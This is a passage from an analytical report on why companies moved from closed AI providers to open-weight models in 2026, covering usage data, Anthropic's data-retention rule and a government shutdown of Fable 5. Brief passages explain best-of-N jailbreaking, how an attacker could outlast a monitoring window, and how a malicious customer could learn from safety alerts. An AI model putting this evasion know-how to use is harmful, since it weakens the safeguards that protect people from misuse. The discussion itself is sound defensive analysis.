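The executives Kulp interviewed that month for the trade publication IT Brew described a lot of experimenting and little adoption. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, called open-weight models one of the three subjects clients raised most, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". The software company Smartsheet was using mostly Anthropic and Amazon models and exploring some open-weight ones. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes open models, saw serious interest from businesses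 in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, which need to keep data on their own machines, and from businesses that have finished building a product and have enough traffic for running costs to matter.

Even companies with enough traffic may leave their hardware idle. In VentureBeat's survey, 81 percent of organisations with AI in live use reported that their graphics processors sat idle at least half the time. Some of those processors are probably rented, but a company that owns a server and uses it half as much as planned pays about twice what it planned for each token.

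### The reasons companies give

Morgan Stanley asked the companies that used their own infrastructure why they did so. Security came first, followed by data sovereignty, which means keeping data under the laws of a chosen country, and then control over the infrastructure. Cost came well behind. The table ranks the reasons by the survey's figures where they are available.

| Reason for running AI on one's own infrastructure | Evidence |
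|---|---|
| Security and privacy | 72% |
| Data location | 57% |
| Control | 54% |
| Lower total cost | 35% |
| Dependence on one supplier | Interviews, no survey figure |
| Providers' safety restrictions | No survey figure |

The order of reasons is different for cloud work in general. In Uptime's 2024 survey, 64 percent of the companies that had moved applications out of the cloud cited higher spending than expected, 33 percent cited performance, and 28 percent cited a change in law or compliance.

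A likely explanation is that AI customers first choose an open-weight model and then choose where to run it. Morgan Stanley lists cost among the main motives for the first choice, along with customisation, control and performance. A company that only wants to save money can usually use a third-party host, so companies that self-host are more likely to object to any outsider receiving their text.

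The wording of the options also affects the ranking. Uptime changed its list between 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 survey, 48 percent chose "IT strategy/leadership directive", which doesn't explain why leaders gave the directive, and 40 percent chose cost pressure. In another survey, summarised by APMdigest, security and compliance came first with 50 percent and cost came third with 44 percent. The ranking for AI comes mainly from one small survey, and a slightly different list might swap reasons that rank next to each other.

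Security can also keep customers with a closed provider. The investment firm a16z surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). More than a third preferred closed models, and The Decoder reports that they cited faster improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff, and data security. Whether a hospital trusts its own servers more than Anthropic's may depend on how good its security team is.

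Evidence on dependence on suppliers comes from individual executives. Smartsheet's chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that most software companies were probably considering open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices. Fortune (2026) also mentions the worry that a provider might use a customer's data to train a competing product. Both worries are about what a supplier might do in future, and a company can address the price risk by keeping a second supplier ready without moving any work.

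None of these surveys lists refusals, blocked requests or safety rules among the reasons. Hobbyists do complain about them, but nobody seems to have asked large companies. If a provider's restriction had made a company leave, its answer would be counted under another reason. A company that left over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would probably tick "security", and one that left after the June 2026 shutdown would tick "control". The 72 percent who named security could include some companies that left over the retention rule, along with banks that had never allowed their records off their premises.

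In Uptime's 2025 survey, about 15 percent of the companies that had moved applications out of the cloud named changing contract or lease terms as a reason. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring departures over safety policies. But the category includes price rises as well as data rules, and the survey covers cloud services of every kind, so the share who left because of a safety policy must be far smaller.

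### Predictions of a mass move

People who run companies also overestimate what they will do. In a Broadcom survey reported in APMdigest's *Private Cloud Outlook 2025*, 69 percent were considering moving work from public to private cloud and a third had done so. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports similar expectations about AI from 259 executives whom the consultancy Capgemini surveyed in September. Their answers show whether they expect use to grow but not by how much, and a company could fulfil the expectation by sending a few more prompts to a third-party host.

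Morgan Stanley did ask for amounts, and its respondents expected open-weight models to rise from 33 to 38 percent of their tokens over the next twelve months. They expected the share of that work run on their own infrastructure to rise from 27 to 29 percent. Together, these changes would raise self-hosting from about 9 to 11 percent of all their tokens. The companies answered three months after Anthropic's retention rule and the Fable 5 shutdown. If those events had persuaded many of them to bring their AI in-house, they should have planned a much larger increase. The survey did not include companies outside the United States, which had more reason to worry about an American export order.

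Among the companies using open-weight models, 94 percent already had machines for AI on their own premises or in rented data-centre space, so a lack of equipment is not what holds them back. They could probably move more work there quite quickly if they had a strong enough reason. That makes the small planned increase more informative, but it also means a future shock could have faster effects than the cloud record suggests. Heavier use could also make self-hosting more economical. In a UBS survey of about 130 companies, only 8 percent were using AI agents at scale in live work. Agents consume far more tokens than chatbots, and a company that adopts them widely may reach the volume at which running its own server saves money.

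Self-hosting can also grow without anyone leaving a provider. Morgan Stanley's central forecast is that large American companies will spend about 30 percent more on tokens over the next year. If their total use grew by the same proportion and their other expectations came true, they would process about 60 percent more text with open-weight models on their own infrastructure, and their use of closed models would still grow by about 20 percent.

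## Usage and spending data on open and closed models

Usage and spending records are a useful check on the surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory or plans. They show a large shift towards open-weight models in 2026, at least among customers who choose models through a router. They can't show how much of that shift was to self-hosting, because a company that runs its own model doesn't appear in most of these records.

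### What each dataset records

OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model and takes a percentage of the price. It publishes token counts for every model and lists the apps that use each one most. Demirer and colleagues collected this data and warn that OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, with a far higher share of young startups than the wider economy. As a check, they used company-level records from Microsoft Azure. Those records cover more established firms but only a limited set of models, and they end in June 2025.

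Most AI traffic doesn't go through a router. OpenRouter's counts exclude usage that companies buy directly from Anthropic or from a host such as Fireworks AI. *Inference Platforms* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts Fireworks alone at 13 trillion tokens a day early in the year. OpenRouter handled about 8 trillion a day in July, after months of very fast growth.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a smaller router called AI Gateway and publishes monthly figures. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight, which leaves out Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Vercel also values all spending at list prices, so the figures don't reflect discounts.

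Ramp sells corporate cards and a bill-payment service, so it can see that a business paid Anthropic but not what the business asked Claude to do. Its index (Ramp, 2026) covers more than 85,000 American businesses, up from about 70,000 earlier. Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the lines on receipts and bills. The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. To estimate the use of open-weight models, Ramp counts companies that pay for "model-serving platforms", which offer many models. These platforms also sell closed models, so the count probably overstates the use of open ones.

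Self-hosting is much harder to measure. Download counts are a poor guide to use, because one download may serve a thousand employees for a year, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, but chip sales don't show how much self-hosting there is, because a chip can run Claude in Amazon's data centre or Qwen on a bank's own servers.

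Ramp's *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) comes closest to an estimate. It separates companies that rent out bare graphics processors, on which customers run their own models, from platforms that run the model for them. In the last quarter of 2025, Ramp's customers spent $260 million on these two services combined and $430 million on the developers of closed models. CoreWeave, which rents out processors, received about 6 percent of the $690 million total, or roughly $41 million, from about 24 customers who spent an average of $1.7 million each. Some of them may have been training models rather than running them. Ramp couldn't identify processors that its customers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and its list of vendors includes no server makers.

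### A falling share of a growing market

Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter at three dates. The table's four laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the column for all other models is calculated by subtraction.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models | All other models | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
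| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period and almost tripled in the last six months. Their share fell because everything else grew more than fifteenfold in those six months. "Everything else" is mostly open-weight models from other developers, but also includes smaller companies' closed models and the four labs' own open-weight ones.

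To keep the share they had in January 2026, the four labs would have needed to process 35.7 trillion tokens a week in July, 22.5 trillion more than they did. Those extra tokens should not all be counted as lost business. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on 100 million tokens from a closed model, then starts a second project and spends another $1,000 on a billion tokens from a cheaper open-weight model. The closed model's share of the company's tokens drops from 100 percent to 9 percent, but its provider still has the customer and the same revenue. *State of AI* found some evidence of this kind of growth in 2025, when very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

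Some customers may have left despite the growth. The labs could have lost a tenth of their January customers and gained several times as many new ones, and the totals for each model would not show the loss.

The reverse happened when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, competitors lost 5.3 percentage points of share during the offer. Most of the leading labs still processed more tokens than before, though Anthropic did not.

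On Vercel's router in July, the four open-weight labs processed 36 percent of tokens but received 8.6 percent of spending, while Anthropic processed 30 percent of tokens and received 65 percent of spending. A provider that lost only its cheapest work would therefore lose a large share of its tokens but little revenue.

Self-hosting can also make closed models look more popular in OpenRouter's figures than they are. If customers had moved 10 trillion weekly tokens of open-weight use from hosts to their own servers in July, OpenRouter's total would have fallen to 48 trillion and the four labs' share would have risen from 23 to 27 percent. Closed models would have appeared to recover just as outsiders became unable to see a large amount of open-weight use.

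### Who receives a routed request

A customer who switches from Claude to DeepSeek on OpenRouter still sends every prompt to at least two companies, OpenRouter and the host that runs the model. OpenRouter sorts a random sample of requests by subject, such as programming, law or role-play. For its study of OpenAI's discounts, it also tracked more than 100,000 customers over time and calculated how many kept using the models afterwards. It left banned accounts out of that analysis, so it evidently bans some customers, and it can do so whichever model they use.

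This is much less than Anthropic can see on its own service. Labelling a request "finance" does not detect fraud, and many hosts keep no prompts. But the host could still investigate a complaint or close the customer's account, so in the break-even formula the customer belongs in t, the share of leavers who go to third-party hosts, not h, the share who self-host.

NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some American users of Chinese models download and run them themselves, but that many use paid hosting companies, which keeps their data in the United States. Those who use hosting companies want to keep their text away from China but are willing to let an American company receive it.

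### How use responds to prices and new models

If customers mostly follow price and quality, those factors are enough to explain a shift towards open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues estimated price sensitivity from hosts competing to sell the same model, which provides little evidence about switching between different models. Lisk (2026), in a study for New York University's business school, examined that choice directly using OpenRouter data. A 10 percent higher price was associated with about 7.8 percent less use, or 11 percent less under a different assumption about market size.

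Lisk's more reliable result is that users substitute more readily among open models or among closed models than between the two groups. A customer annoyed by a price rise at one closed provider is therefore more likely to switch to another closed provider than to an open-weight model. Customers might react differently to a new data rule, because switching to another closed provider avoids the higher price but still gives an outsider their confidential text.

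A larger test began when OpenRouter offered half off two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. Three days in, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna. Together, the discount and list-price cuts reduced Terra's price by 60 percent and Luna's by 90 percent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models at the time.

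Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and that of Luna 13.8-fold. At the discounted prices, spending on Terra would have slightly more than doubled, and spending on Luna would have risen by 38 percent. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use would have grown somewhat anyway. But use of Sol, the strongest model in the same family, which launched on the same day and stayed at full price, grew by only 11 percent. About three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models.

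Almost a third of the customers who tried the discounted models were still using them in the six days after the offer ended. Discounts can evidently shift a lot of traffic within days, in this case towards a closed provider, without any change in providers' safety rules.

New models can have effects nearly as large. Fradkin (2025), an earlier analysis by one of Demirer's co-authors, found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases took users from rivals, while others mainly attracted new users. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models.

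Vercel describes the demand for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, as "new rather than diverted", because older Kimi models lost only a little traffic. But some of K3's traffic could have come from Claude or GPT. Among Vercel teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use between models.

### When the shift happened

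Demirer and colleagues found that the open-weight share of OpenRouter traffic grew until August 2025, then declined through the end of the year. It began rising again early in 2026. *U.S. tech companies turn to Chinese AI models as domestic costs skyrocket* reports that Chinese models had processed more than 30 percent of American companies' OpenRouter tokens every week since February, up from an average of 11 percent over the previous year. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter use grew fastest in the months after March.

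| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens among the ten largest labs on OpenRouter | 40% (March) | 60% (mid-June) |
| Four Chinese open-weight labs' share of tokens on Vercel | 11% (April) | 36% (July) |
| The same four labs' share of spending on Vercel | Under 4% (April) | 8.6% (July) |
| AI-buying companies on Ramp that pay for a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January) | 6.4% (August) |
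| DeepSeek's share of tokens in Ramp's sample | 0.1% (late September) | 0.2% (late October) |

The first row comes from *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a site that compiles OpenRouter's daily counts. The last row is much lower than the others partly because Ramp's token data cover only companies that connect their AI accounts to one of its products, and may miss DeepSeek models bought through a host. But the gap also suggests that router customers are unusual.

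Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June, and the government's order followed three days later. The open-weight share on OpenRouter rose from 40 to 60 percent between March and mid-June. Only about a week of that period came after the rule, so most of the reversal probably happened earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* links the rise of open-weight models to the June restrictions, and quotes a startup founder who began to see them as an alternative when Fable 5 disappeared. But its main figure, a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI from 55 to 33 percent, covers January to June, and the restrictions can explain only the part of the fall that came in the last weeks.

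Vercel's figures are even harder to explain by restrictions, because Google lost the most. Its share of tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's grew from under 1 percent to a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants. Google had no part in the June retention rule or the shutdown, and the share of Anthropic, which was involved in both, fell two points between June and July.

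The timing of the growth in open-weight use fits the launch of better Chinese models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows DeepSeek reaching 22.6 percent of tokens in June. In July, more than 90 percent of the growth in open-weight spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, which had just released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. These models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so their buyers weren't simply looking for the lowest price.

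Agents make the shift to open-weight models look larger when measured in tokens than it would in customers. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor because people gave it long tasks. If one customer in ten adopts an open-weight agent and uses twelve times as many tokens as each of the others, that customer will use more tokens than the other nine combined.

One restriction that did come early enough to contribute was Anthropic's April ban on using flat-rate subscriptions inside third-party tools. Some customers may have turned to a router and a cheaper model as a result, but the rule was about payment, not safety.

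Price therefore looks like the strongest cause at the cheap end of the market, and the new models' quality matters more at the expensive end. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) also attributes the boom in routing to concern about costs. A recent price rise at DeepSeek could help separate the two causes. The company raised the output price of its leading model by 350 percent on 17 August, according to Wang Zhiyuan's commentary *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. If low prices attracted DeepSeek's customers, many should have left by the end of the year.

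### Companies that moved for cost or control

Individual cases can show why a company switched. Lindy, the startup that left Claude for DeepSeek, makes AI assistants for email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, above payroll, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper. Lindy switched in June, the same month as Anthropic's retention rule and the shutdown, so someone looking only at the timing could mistake those events for the cause. NPR doesn't report who runs the model for Lindy.

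Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It released Composer 2 in March without naming Kimi, but outside developers identified Kimi as the base model within a day. Cursor's founder then said the company had tested the available base models and found Kimi the strongest. Moonshot said Cursor had accessed Kimi through Fireworks, a third-party host. Programmers who use Composer send their code to Cursor, so for them Cursor is the provider.

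Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and has OpenAI as an investor, gave cost and control as its reasons. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, the investor Tunguz describes an early test on 100 legal tasks. Further training raised the share that Kimi K2.6 completed in full from 11 to 15 percent, compared with 14 percent for Claude Opus. Running all 100 tasks cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus. In August, Harvey released a model that it had trained from Kimi K3. The training raised the share of Harvey's legal tasks that the model completed from 10.8 to 19.7 percent.

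Wang interprets "control" as protection against a supplier that might raise prices, change its terms or enter the customer's own business. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, had a similar motive when it spent $40 million on its own model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Its technology chief compared using another company's model to renting a house and never building equity. Wang also connects these decisions to the June shutdown, but Cursor made its choice three months before the shutdown.

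| Company | Open-weight model | Main reason | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | DeepSeek V4 | Cost | Unclear |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5, with further training | Quality | Fireworks' platform |
| Harvey | Kimi K3, with further training | Cost and control | Unclear |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5, with further training | Ownership | Unclear |

A company that has trained its own version of a model is more likely to self-host than one that uses the standard version, though hosts such as Fireworks also run customers' modified models. The large bank in the UBS research, which put Qwen on its own premises to control spending, is a clearer example of self-hosting than any of these four.

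Even if Harvey runs its model on its own machines, it can still monitor the law firms that use it. They send it their documents, and it can keep records and close accounts like any other provider. A closed developer that used to process Harvey's requests could no longer see them or compare a suspicious one with requests from outside the legal profession.

Other companies have given similar reasons. Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes DoorDash's Fang, who called a Moonshot model "better quality" and cheaper. Quartz (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 joined Claude and ChatGPT among the five models used most by customers of LaunchLemonade, a supplier to regulated industries. None of these companies named refusals or a provider's monitoring as its reason.

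### How much of the change safety policy could explain

Ramp's figures allow a rough comparison of the months before and after the June events. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that the share of AI-buying companies paying for a model-serving platform rose from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June, an average of 0.26 percentage points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 6.3 percent in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives the actual August share as 6.4 percent, which is equal to 3.6 percent of all businesses on Ramp.

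The difference is about one AI-buying company in a thousand, and it may not be real. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) reports 6.1 percent for July, a rise of 0.2 points, which implies that the June figure was revised to 5.9 percent. If June was 5.9 percent, growth was no faster after June than before.

Few companies that paid for a model-serving platform had left the closed providers. In June, 96.4 percent of them also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The remaining 3.6 percent amount to about two in every thousand AI-buying companies, and some may never have been customers of either provider. Companies using these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for AI-buying companies generally. They look like heavy AI users who are adding suppliers.

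Anthropic kept gaining customers after its rule took effect. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose from 42.4 percent in June to 44.8 percent in October. But this share doesn't show whether customers moved part of their usage elsewhere, and a few such moves could matter a great deal. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

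Vercel's spending figures fill some of that gap, because the closed labs' share of spending would fall if heavy users moved their work to open-weight models on the same router. The combined share of the four largest closed labs dropped to 89 percent in July, after seven months at 93 percent or more, and Google accounted for most of the decline. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together lost at most a few percentage points, in a month when two strong open-weight rivals were newly available. Safety policy can account for no more than those few points, which also include any effects of price and quality.

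Most of the growth in open-weight tokens also went to models that couldn't replace the ones Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic's retention rule applied only to its most capable class of models. The most-used model on Vercel's router in July was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which costs a sixteenth of the average price per token. A customer who needed Fable 5 for difficult work would hardly have chosen V4 Flash instead. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are more plausible substitutes, so any customers who left over the rule are more likely to appear in those models' traffic.

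These datasets therefore do not show a measurable number of users leaving because of safety policy, though a small or highly concentrated effect could still be present. Detecting one would require records of the same customers before and after a rule took effect. OpenRouter already has such records for the customers it tracked through OpenAI's discounts, and it could use the same method to trace where Fable 5's users sent their requests after 9 June. Even then, it could not distinguish a customer who moved to a private server from one who went directly to Anthropic or stopped using AI.

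## What customers did when data terms and access changed

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it could store every prompt and answer for 30 days. On 12 June, it switched the model off under a government order. Each event was close to a natural experiment, in which a change affects some people but not others, so comparing the two groups shows its effect. Only the storage requirement was Anthropic's own safety policy, but most of the available figures mix the effects of the two events because they happened three days apart.

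### A condition on a new model

The retention rule did not disrupt customers' existing work. Nobody had used Fable 5 under zero data retention (ZDR), and older Claude models kept their old terms, so a company that objected to the rule could keep using those models as before.

At launch, Anthropic made no exception for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), even if they bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Complying took little technical work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a request from a ZDR workspace returns an error until an administrator turns on retention there and accepts extra terms. Requests made before that are still not stored. Customers on Microsoft's cloud had to use a separate Azure subscription.

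Anthropic justified the rule partly by citing best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. If a safety classifier misses one variation in 200, an attacker who tries 300 has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one through. Stored prompts would make the series obvious, but Anthropic could also detect it by counting blocked requests on each account, which requires no stored text. The case for retention is stronger for espionage and extortion campaigns, where each request may look acceptable, leaving no blocks to count.

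### Why some customers refused

The legal work was harder than the technical work. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some industries also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers objected to who reviewed their data, not to the review. A bank that already monitors its own staff, for example, may accept a search for misuse but be unable to let Anthropic's employees read the results.

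Storing data also creates risks that a promise not to train on it does not reduce. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) points out that attackers can steal stored text and courts can demand it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, for instance, the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data. The article also objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as unsafe, and therefore which conversations its reviewers may open.

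According to the same article, which gives no number, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored its private questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless competitors adopted one too.

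In the best-known refusal, Microsoft reportedly restricted employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while lawyers examined the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Free Press Journal adds that the restriction applied to the model menu in the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Other Claude models stayed on the menu because they still ran under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft encouraged employees to use its own alternatives, but programmers who wanted Claude could still pick an older version in Copilot.

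In the break-even model, this refusal does not increase the self-hosting share. Anthropic did not get the logs it wanted, but it lost none of the visibility it had before June. Microsoft is an unusual customer because it develops its own models and sells Claude to others, but any company with ZDR could have made the same choice.

### The reversal of 1 September

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would back down because "they'll see it in the revenue", Constellation Research reports. News of a change leaked in August, a day after OpenAI published its plan to keep zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Levie was right about the outcome, but the timing fits pressure from a competitor at least as well as a loss of revenue.

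Under the new terms Anthropic announced on 1 September, eligible customers could temporarily use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention (ZDR), and would later move to a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The temporary arrangement covers only a customer's own internal applications. A bank can use it for its analysts, for example, but a company that sells a Claude-based product to banks may offer it only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

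EFS separates storage, detection and review, all of which Anthropic had kept for itself in June. For a bank that buys directly from Anthropic and uses all the options, it works as follows:

1. An employee sends a prompt, Claude answers, and the usual live checks run.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, under the bank's encryption keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
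3. An automated system reads a rolling window of the stored text and looks for patterns, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of a stolen access key.
4. When it finds one, it writes an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The bank's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

Ordinary ZDR rules out the third step. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on a single request might find only a login or a file search.

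Different companies run the detection depending on where the customer buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs it, and the data never leaves that company's environment. The table compares these arrangements with the June rule and with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI previewed in August.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who looks for patterns across requests | Who reviews an alert |
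|---|---|---|---|
| June rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic staff |
| Temporary ZDR | Normally nobody | Nobody, from stored text | Normally no stored text to review |
| EFS, bought from Anthropic | The customer | Anthropic's automated system | The customer |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google's service | The customer, in that cloud | The cloud company's automated system | The customer |
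| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys the customer controls | OpenAI's automated system | OpenAI receives a label for the type of activity |

### What the new system keeps and gives up

EFS should work best when an honest customer has a dishonest employee, a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. The customer wants to stop the problem and knows things that Anthropic does not, such as whether the employee whose key was active at 3 a.m. was on holiday. Help Net Security notes that nobody at Anthropic reads the alerts, so the customer has to find people to read them. A company with an overworked security team could leave an alert unopened for weeks.

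Anthropic's design, which sends alerts to the customer, works much worse if the customer is the culprit. A fraud ring that passed as a legitimate business would receive the alerts about its own fraud and could use them to learn which behaviour to avoid. Anthropic decides who is eligible, which should keep most such groups out, and its live classifiers and enforcement systems still cover the traffic. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because its label goes to OpenAI, which could then question the customer or close the account, even if the label were only "suspected cyberattack".

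Anthropic also gives up much of the material for its threat reports, because its investigators can no longer read the conversations behind an alert. Comparing customers also becomes harder, as it already is when companies host their own models. Where Amazon runs the detection, Anthropic would hold none of the text, so banks hit by the same criminal group would have to tell one another or Anthropic about the attacks.

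Anthropic says that detection needs data stored for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security found no statement of how long the rolling window runs. An attacker who spread the work over a period longer than that window might escape notice. EFS offers privacy from people, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observes that the provider's software still has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. A customer that will not let any outside system read its documents has as much reason to self-host under EFS as it had in June.

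For other customers, EFS may bring in work that no provider saw before. Anthropic quotes one company as saying that the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously could not. That company had been doing the work without AI, so refusing a data rule does not necessarily lead a company to an open-weight model. The quote is weak evidence of how common this is, because Anthropic chose which statements to publish and the customers who helped design the system were large and self-selected.

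Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and by early December Anthropic had only partly rolled it out. Pogorelec describes a public beta for eligible organisations on Anthropic's own platform, the Amazon version of that platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The 30-day retention rule is still the default for Fable and Mythos models, and customers need Anthropic's permission to avoid it, so the reversal mainly helps businesses that Anthropic has approved.

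### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government order of 12 June required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

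Mythos 5 returned first, to a few customers. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June allowed its release to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

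Few customers can have depended on Fable 5 by then, because it had been available to them for only three days. Most were probably still testing it and could return to the Claude model they had used the week before, so switching back took little immediate effort. The order may have had more effect on customers' expectations, because a government had shown that it could remove a leading model overnight.

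OpenAI could not take in everyone who drew that conclusion, because soon after the order it agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6, Hürriyet Daily News reports. For a few weeks, the government was therefore limiting access to the strongest models of two leading closed providers. If such a shock were going to push many businesses towards open-weight models, June was a likely time for it to happen.

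Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told the newspaper that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. He said customers who might once have chosen either Anthropic or OpenAI now buy from several suppliers. This practice, called multi-homing, protects a company against a shutdown but leaves most of its prompts with the same providers.

### Spending before, during and after

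A June total is hard to interpret because it combines eight days before Fable 5 launched, three days of sales and 19 days when the model was largely or wholly unavailable. The table gives the closest readings on either side.

| Measure | Before | June | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $47 billion (May) | — | $65 billion (July) |
| Businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic | — | 42.4% | 44.8% (October) |
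| AI-buying companies on Ramp paying for a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January) | 5.8–5.9% | 6.4% (August) |
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share on OpenRouter | 55% (January) | 33% | — |
| Closed models from four US labs, share on OpenRouter | 62% (January) | — | 23% (late July) |

Zhao reports that the withdrawal clearly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. Even so, annualised revenue (one month's sales projected over a year) was 38 percent higher in July than in May. Some investors had hoped for more than $80 billion, but the gap between that figure and $65 billion shows only that the most optimistic forecast was wrong. Customers leaving is one of many possible reasons for the gap.

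Ramp's and OpenRouter's readings seem to conflict because they cover different customers and periods. Readings from 8 June and 30 June would be much more useful than a pair taken half a year apart.

Ramp's index also misses the customers with the strongest reason to react, because it tracks American businesses and the order was aimed at foreigners. A German manufacturer that moved to its own servers in June would not appear in the index, and if it had bought Claude directly from Anthropic, it would not appear in OpenRouter's data either.

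### What the 11 percent measures

In August, Ramp's data gave the clearest sign that customers were not taking up Fable 5. According to the text of Zhao's article, the model accounted for 11 percent of companies' spending on all Anthropic products. At that rate, a business that spends half its AI budget on Anthropic would spend 5.5 percent of the budget on Fable 5. The article's headline incorrectly gives the 11 percent as a share of companies' total spending.

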